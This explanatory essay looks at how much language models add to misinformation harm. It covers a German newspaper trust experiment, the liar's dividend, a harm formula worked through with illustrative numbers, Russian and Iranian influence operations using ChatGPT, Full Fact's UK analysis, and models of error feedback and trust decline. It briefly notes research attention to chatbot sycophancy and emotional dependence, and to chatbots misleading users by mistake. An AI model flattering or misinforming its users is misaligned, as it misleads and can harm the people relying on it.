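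The best evidence on trust in the news comes from *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), a large field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In early 2025, 17,199 readers, most of them subscribers, took one of two short quizzes, in which they had to either identify AI-generated pictures or say where photographs had been taken. The AI quiz was so hard that readers got only 28% of its questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers.

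The AI quiz increased readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered their trust in news outlets and social media platforms, but only by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. Trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the newspaper that ran the quiz, fell by about 0.02 points from 2.9 out of 3. Yet readers who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often over the next three days than those who took the other quiz. After five months, they were 1.1 percentage points more likely to have kept their subscriptions, which means about a third fewer had cancelled.

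Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which readers choose a source according to how unreliable it is compared with others. AI fakes increase the unreliability of most sources by Δ, but a careful newspaper can filter out some of the fakes, so its unreliability rises by only α × Δ, where α is between 0 and 1. If the newspaper's unreliability rises from 1 to 2 while social media's rises from 3 to 6, readers have reason to trust both less, but the newspaper's advantage grows from 2 to 4, so they can come to rely on it more.

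The experiment is good evidence that a reminder about AI fakes doesn't automatically drive people away from the news. But it tested pictures, not chatbot text, and the participants already liked the newspaper enough to pay for it. People who trust no outlet might respond by giving up on news. The researchers also looked for longer-term effects in a February 2026 survey of a different sample of 1,683 people, and detected no effect on concern or trust. But trust in the newspaper averaged 2.997 out of 3 in that survey, so there was hardly any variation to explain. Other evidence on how long a loss of trust lasts is weaker still. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people partly regained their trust in a robot within the same session, and regained more if the robot explained itself.

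Trust in news is at a ten-year low, according to the University of Oxford's summary of the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, although people still largely trust the outlets they know best. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news, so direct experience of chatbots' errors is unlikely to explain much of the decline. People could still lose trust because of what they hear about AI. *Echoes of Doubt* notes that people encounter misinformation online less often than many assume, while public concern about it is fairly high. Exaggerated warnings could therefore increase distrust by themselves.

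### Dismissing real evidence as fake

General doubt may also help liars. A politician recorded taking a bribe can claim that the recording was made with AI. Researchers call this advantage the *liar's dividend*. The claim can work even if no fake exists, as long as the public knows that one was possible. In the German quiz, readers did barely better than chance at picking out AI-generated pictures, which suggests that the claim would often be hard to refute by eye.

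*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, *American Political Science Review*, 2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true reports misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses attributed to the politicians. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation received more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic was largely ineffective when participants saw the scandal on video, and it did not lower their general trust in the media.

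Falsely calling evidence fake can work, but in these experiments it worked best against text, which was easy to forge long before LLMs existed. AI's main effect may be to make real video easier to dismiss too. The experiments predate the most convincing AI-generated video, and people who have since seen many such clips may accept the excuse more readily. The excuse will help less when people can turn to someone they trust to authenticate a recording. A newspaper that has kept its readers' trust can explain where a video came from and who else witnessed the event, but this won't persuade people who distrust the newspaper.

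## How much harm language models add

Forged documents, false rumours and bad medical advice all existed long before LLMs, so models can cause a lot of harm that would mostly have happened anyway. Measuring the added harm requires comparing the world with a *counterfactual baseline*, which is what people would have read, believed and done without the model.

For false answers, one can write the expected harm as a product:

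H = N × f × b × a × h

The total harm from false answers is H = N × f × b × a × h, where N is the number of answers people read, f is the share that are false, b is the share of false answers that readers believe, a is the share of those beliefs that people act on, and h is the average harm per act. The added harm is H for the model minus H for whatever people would have used instead.

Suppose people ask a chatbot a million health questions. All the numbers in this example are invented. The chatbot answers 5% of the questions falsely, and people believe 40% of the false answers and act on a tenth of those beliefs. Each act costs £50 on average in wasted money, lost time and illness. That makes 50,000 false answers, 20,000 false beliefs, 2,000 harmful acts and £100,000 of harm. The same people could have taken their questions to a health website or a social media group, where they would also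 have acted on a tenth of their false beliefs:

| Source | False | Believed | Harmful acts | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5% | 40% | 2,000 | £100,000 |
| Health website | 4% | 30% | 1,200 | £60,000 |
| Social media group | 20% | 30% | 6,000 | £300,000 |

The chatbot adds £40,000 of harm if it replaces the website and prevents £200,000 if it replaces the social media group. If it replaces both, the harm it adds equals the harm it prevents when one question in six would otherwise have gone to the group. An audit of the chatbot alone can't show which source people would otherwise have used. The few real comparisons found that chatbots left state propaganda unchallenged less often than search engines did, and that 2024 chatbots were about as useful as the web for deciding what to do about symptoms.

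The formula leaves out the benefits of correct answers. If a chatbot's convenience leads people to ask questions they would otherwise have ignored, the extra questions raise N and therefore H, even though some answers may send a person with chest pain to hospital in time. The formula also fits health advice better than it fits polarisation or lost trust, where the harm may be a change in someone's feelings rather than an act.

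Audits measure f and experiments measure b, but few studies measure what people do afterwards or how much harm results. If the true values of f, b, a and h could each be half or twice the estimate, the product could be 16 times too high or too low. Rare disasters can also be hard to see in the average harm per act. In the example, an average of £50 could mean that one act in 2,000 does £100,000 of damage and the rest do none. A study that followed 200 of the people who acted would then have a one in ten chance of including the person who was badly hurt.

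### Demand, supply and reach

Propagandists have to seek out readers, whereas a chatbot's users come to it. After the release of ChatGPT, many commentators predicted a flood of machine-written propaganda. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded* that these predictions were overblown. They examined the fears that generative AI would produce more misinformation, better misinformation and misinformation tailored to each reader.

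Their reply to the first was that demand, not supply, limits misinformation. In 2023 false stories were already cheap to produce and free to read, yet the average internet user read very few. A small group of very active users did most of the reading, and they tended to be strong partisans or to have little trust in institutions. LLMs increase the number of texts that exist, but N in the product counts only the texts that people read.

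Evidence from a real campaign has since shown that LLMs increase the supply of misinformation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word from outlets such as RT. Its operators then began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the published text sometimes included the model's notes about its instructions, such as a note that the article favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand, and covered a wider range of subjects.

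The researchers had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, taken from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Readers found the two sets about equally persuasive and the site equally credible.

The operators of DC Weekly therefore seem to have gained something from the technology, although other things at the site may have changed at the same time. The study is weaker evidence against the argument about demand, because it did not measure how many real readers the extra articles found. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine. Alongside it, the operators published more than a dozen carefully crafted false stories. One claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. If the rewritten news helped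 these stories spread, LLMs can add harm even when nobody believes, or even reads, most of what they write.

On quality, Simon and colleagues pointed out that Photoshop had long made convincing fakes possible, and that most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved falsehoods. AI might also improve accurate journalism. They estimated that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content to outweigh it, because people see so much more reliable content. For example, if people read 50 reliable articles for every misleading one, a 1% increase in reliable reading adds as many articles as a 50% increase in misleading reading. This argument is good on what people read but weaker on harm, since an accurate article read by one person does not help another who has followed dangerous advice. Later experiments,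 in which AI systems out-argued elite debaters, suggest that LLMs can make persuasion more effective, at least among people willing to have a conversation.

Part of the argument about tailored messages has held up well. Reaching people costs more than writing for them, and in the largest persuasion experiment, personal information about the user added less than half a point. But the 2023 claim by Simon and colleagues that LLMs held no direct information about their users is now out of date, because chatbots can remember what people tell them and adjust their answers accordingly.

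Simon and colleagues set aside a fourth fear, that chatbots mislead their users by mistake. They expected this to happen to some people but saw no clear route by which such mistakes could spread and endanger society. However, the same mistake can appear in thousands of private conversations without anyone sharing it, and nobody has to pay to reach the users, because they asked for the answer. The sceptical case is therefore much stronger against fears of mass propaganda than against fears of false answers. Simon and colleagues also relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies and accepted that the effects could be larger elsewhere. Simon and Altay later applied the same argument to elections in *Generative AI and elections*.

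### Strong effects in experiments, few outside them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks published in February 2026, used much newer evidence and reached a similar conclusion about scale. It finds that AI systems clearly change people's beliefs in experiments. In one experiment, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system, compared with 9 after they talked to a person. In another, 1,506 people wrote about social media with biased AI suggestions. Their beliefs moved by 13 points, and fewer than 30% of them noticed the bias.

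Outside experiments, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread, or that it is effective compared with what people write. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns using their models found few signs that people had shared the content widely. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading is classified as AI-generated. Differences between experiments and ordinary life could explain this. Someone has to pay to put a message in front of people, those people hear competing views, and being wrong has more serious consequences for them than for a participant in a study.

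The 1% figure is probably too low, because it leaves out AI text that nobody recognised. The companies also know mainly about the campaigns they caught, and researchers can't ethically test realistic manipulation on an unsuspecting public, so a lack of evidence shouldn't be treated as proof of safety. Still, a campaign that changed millions of minds would normally have to reach millions of people, and it is harder to hide an audience that large than to hide who or what wrote the text.

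The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers have shifted their attention from mass-produced falsehoods to subtler influences such as sycophancy and emotional dependence. ChatGPT's weekly users had grown from 200 million to 700 million in a year, and tens of millions of people were using AI companion apps. In 2023 Simon and colleagues had called it entirely speculative that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation. People now do form relationships with chatbots, although that alone does not show that the chatbots misinform them.

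### Campaigns that used language models

OpenAI regularly describes accounts it has banned for covert influence work. LLMs usually play a supporting part in these campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that their operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

The International Burke Institute presented itself as a community of experts in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute's articles, but not to write the articles themselves. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of them under the wrong author's name. An article on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an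 Australian professor of food science.

The posts typically got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Category Three means the campaign was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. OpenAI rated another set of accounts, which appeared to amplify Chinese influence efforts, as Category One, which means they were active on a single platform and showed no sign of spreading further.

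LLMs may also make misinformation easier to distribute. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Automating these tasks saves labour, but it doesn't ensure that anyone notices the posts.

Getting a real news outlet to publish the story works better for a propagandist, who then reaches the outlet's existing audience and gains some of its trust. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 stories under their names. The operators offered these to small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them. The Pravda network benefits in the same way if chatbots cite its pages, because it then reaches the chatbots'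 users.

LLMs also work against such campaigns. Ahmed reports that the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that they consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories about elections. But most could not recognise AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

Openly political use has grown much faster than these covert campaigns. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), cites the Wesleyan Media Project's count of 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. An AI-generated advertisement isn't necessarily false, and these figures don't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote. They are consistent with the view that reaching an audience is the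 expensive part, since campaigns that could make advertisements cheaply still spent large sums on them. About two weeks after the election, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about the technology's reliability and effectiveness remained open.

### Fact-checked fakes in the UK

A British analysis from October 2026 comes close to applying the harm product to real cases. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, took 112 items that Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. They asked whether each item was substantially false, whether a belief in it could lead to real harm, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people were able and motivated to act. An item that failed at any stage had little or no potential for specific harm:

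| Where the item failed | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 17 | A fake picture of Nicolás Maduro in US custody, when he really was in custody |
| No harmful consequence | 19 | A sports car that survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Too few believers | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage, viewed 1.8 million times |
| Believers unable or unmotivated to act | 6 | A video of Hurricane Melissa, which convinced people far from its path |

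The other 46 items (41%) passed every stage. They included a fake article that used the name of the financial expert Martin Lewis to promote a trading platform, and an image of an imaginary gang with axes in a Birmingham hospital.

Passing shows only that the conditions for harm existed. One AI-generated image appeared to show a man injured in the Bondi Beach shooting having fake blood put on his face. People responded with antisemitic abuse and threats. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged this response severe enough to damage somebody's health, but found no evidence that it had done so in this case. The 41% also can't be applied to AI-generated falsehoods in general, because fact-checkers pick claims that are spreading widely or look dangerous.

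Only two of the 112 items in the sample were chatbot text, and the rest were pictures and videos. Full Fact was certain that AI had played a part in just 33. In many videos, a voice like that of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced invented fines and taxes, and the fact-checkers sometimes couldn't tell whether it came from AI or a skilled impersonator. Where an impersonator could have supplied the voice, much of the harm could have happened without AI, which adds harm mainly by making such videos quicker and cheaper to produce.

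Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of Full Fact's checks during the study period, up from 8% a year earlier. This isn't directly comparable with the 1% in the International AI Safety Report, because the 24% is a share of the claims that the charity chose to investigate, while the 1% is a share of flagged social media content. But Full Fact's figure weakens any argument that AI fakes are too rare to be worth studying.

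Of the 112 items, 22 had at least a million views, and more than half of those had little or no potential for specific harm. A tiny audience can be enough to cause harm if it includes someone powerful. Few South Africans in 2000 had heard the false theory that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, but President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy with disastrous results. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also cite a recent case in which the chief of West Midlands Police apologised after the force used an AI error to justify a ban on fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. A survey of ordinary users would miss such cases, where N is small but h is very large.

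### What incident databases count

Another way to estimate harm is to collect known cases. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI, listed 109 incidents under misinformation. That was about 11% of the 988 it had sorted into the MIT repository's categories.

The number depends on how the categories are defined. It excludes most influence campaigns, because the database puts them in a separate category, "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", which contains 84 incidents. Another 115 incidents concern unfair discrimination and misrepresentation. Adding both groups would nearly triple the count to 308, but the database covers all kinds of AI, and many of these incidents do not involve LLMs.

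Software assigned the categories, which is another source of error. If it wrongly put 3% of the other 879 incidents under misinformation, about 26 of the 109 would not belong there. It may also have missed some misinformation incidents.

The most serious limitation is that the database depends largely on press reports. It tends to capture cases like that of a lawyer who cites invented cases in court, which makes a good story and leaves a public record, and to miss cases like that of a patient who postpones a check-up after a falsely reassuring answer. The number of reports can rise because models do more harm, more people use them or editors have become more interested in AI. The amount of harm per incident also varies, since an incident may involve one person or a million.

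As with the bromide poisoning, reported cases can prove that a kind of harm occurs but not how often. The database also can't show how much harm would have occurred without language models. If a chatbot talks somebody out of a dangerous remedy, journalists have no incident to report.

### Effects that build up slowly

The harm product counts each answer as a separate event, so it leaves out errors that pass from one model to the next and the damage that one person's false beliefs do to other people.

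Models can pick up errors from pages that earlier models wrote. A toy calculation shows how this might develop. Let e be the error rate of the current model, s the share of the next model's training text that the current model wrote, q the error rate of text by people, and n the rate of new errors that each model adds. If a model copies errors in proportion to how often they appear, then

next e = n + (1 − s) × q + s × e

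After many generations, the error rate settles at q + n/(1 − s). With invented values of 2% for q and 1% for n, the rate is 3% if models learn only from people, 4% if half the text comes from models, and 12% if 90% does. On these assumptions, the feedback adds few errors until machine-written text dominates a subject, which is more likely for obscure subjects that few people write about.

The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects errors. If developers or editors removed half of the errors from machine-written text before training, the error rate in the 90% case would settle at about 2.2%, which is lower than if models learned only from uncorrected human text. The result therefore depends as much on correction as on the amount of machine-written text. A related worry is *model collapse*, in which models that learn repeatedly from their own output gradually lose rare information, even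 if none of the text is false.

Trust may also decline in a way that no single answer explains. Malhotra (2026), in *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, compares trust to a fishery, which everyone shares and which can collapse even though no individual takes much. In the simulation, a shared stock of trust, T, lies between 0 and 1 and changes according to

change in T = α × G × (1 − T) − β × M × T

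G and M are the average attention people give to credible content and to misinformation, respectively. The constants α and β set how strongly attention to credible content repairs trust and how strongly attention to misinformation damages it. Malhotra assumes that trust also affects attention, because credible content takes more mental effort to process when trust is low and misinformation takes more when trust is high.

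This assumption largely determines the result. Suppose that everybody has the same fixed taste for misinformation, η, between 0 and 1, and ignore the influence of neighbours and a small constant in the formulas. Malhotra's equations then make G equal to (1 − η) × T and M equal to η × (1 − T), so that

change in T = T × (1 − T) × [α × (1 − η) − β × η]

The expression in square brackets is constant. If it is positive, trust rises until it is complete, and if it is negative, trust falls to zero. When η is 0.5, the outcome depends only on whether α or β is larger, however small the difference. The possibility of total collapse is thus built into the equations, so the simulation can't be evidence that real societies are at risk of it.

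In the full simulation, people copy their neighbours' tastes, move closer to neighbours with similar beliefs, and sometimes replace a dissimilar contact with a similar one. The outcomes are more varied, and depending on the settings, trust recovers, collapses or stays in between, and people may split into separate camps. Trust recovery depends mostly on the balance between α and β, but the split depends on how strongly people prefer similar contacts. If society works like this, restoring trust would not be enough to reunite a divided public.

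The equations don't include an LLM. Chatbots could increase M if they draw attention to falsehoods, or G if they are more accurate than the sources they replace. Malhotra tested the simulation with a temporary surge of misinformation, and trust and attention then shifted as intended. This checks that the model works as designed, but it doesn't show that people behave the same way.

In Malhotra's simulation, a fall in shared trust pushes people away from credible content. The experiment with *Süddeutsche Zeitung* gives some reason to doubt that people react this way, since the newspaper's readers visited it more often even as their trust in the news fell slightly. A version of the simulation with a separate level of trust for each outlet could produce quite different results.
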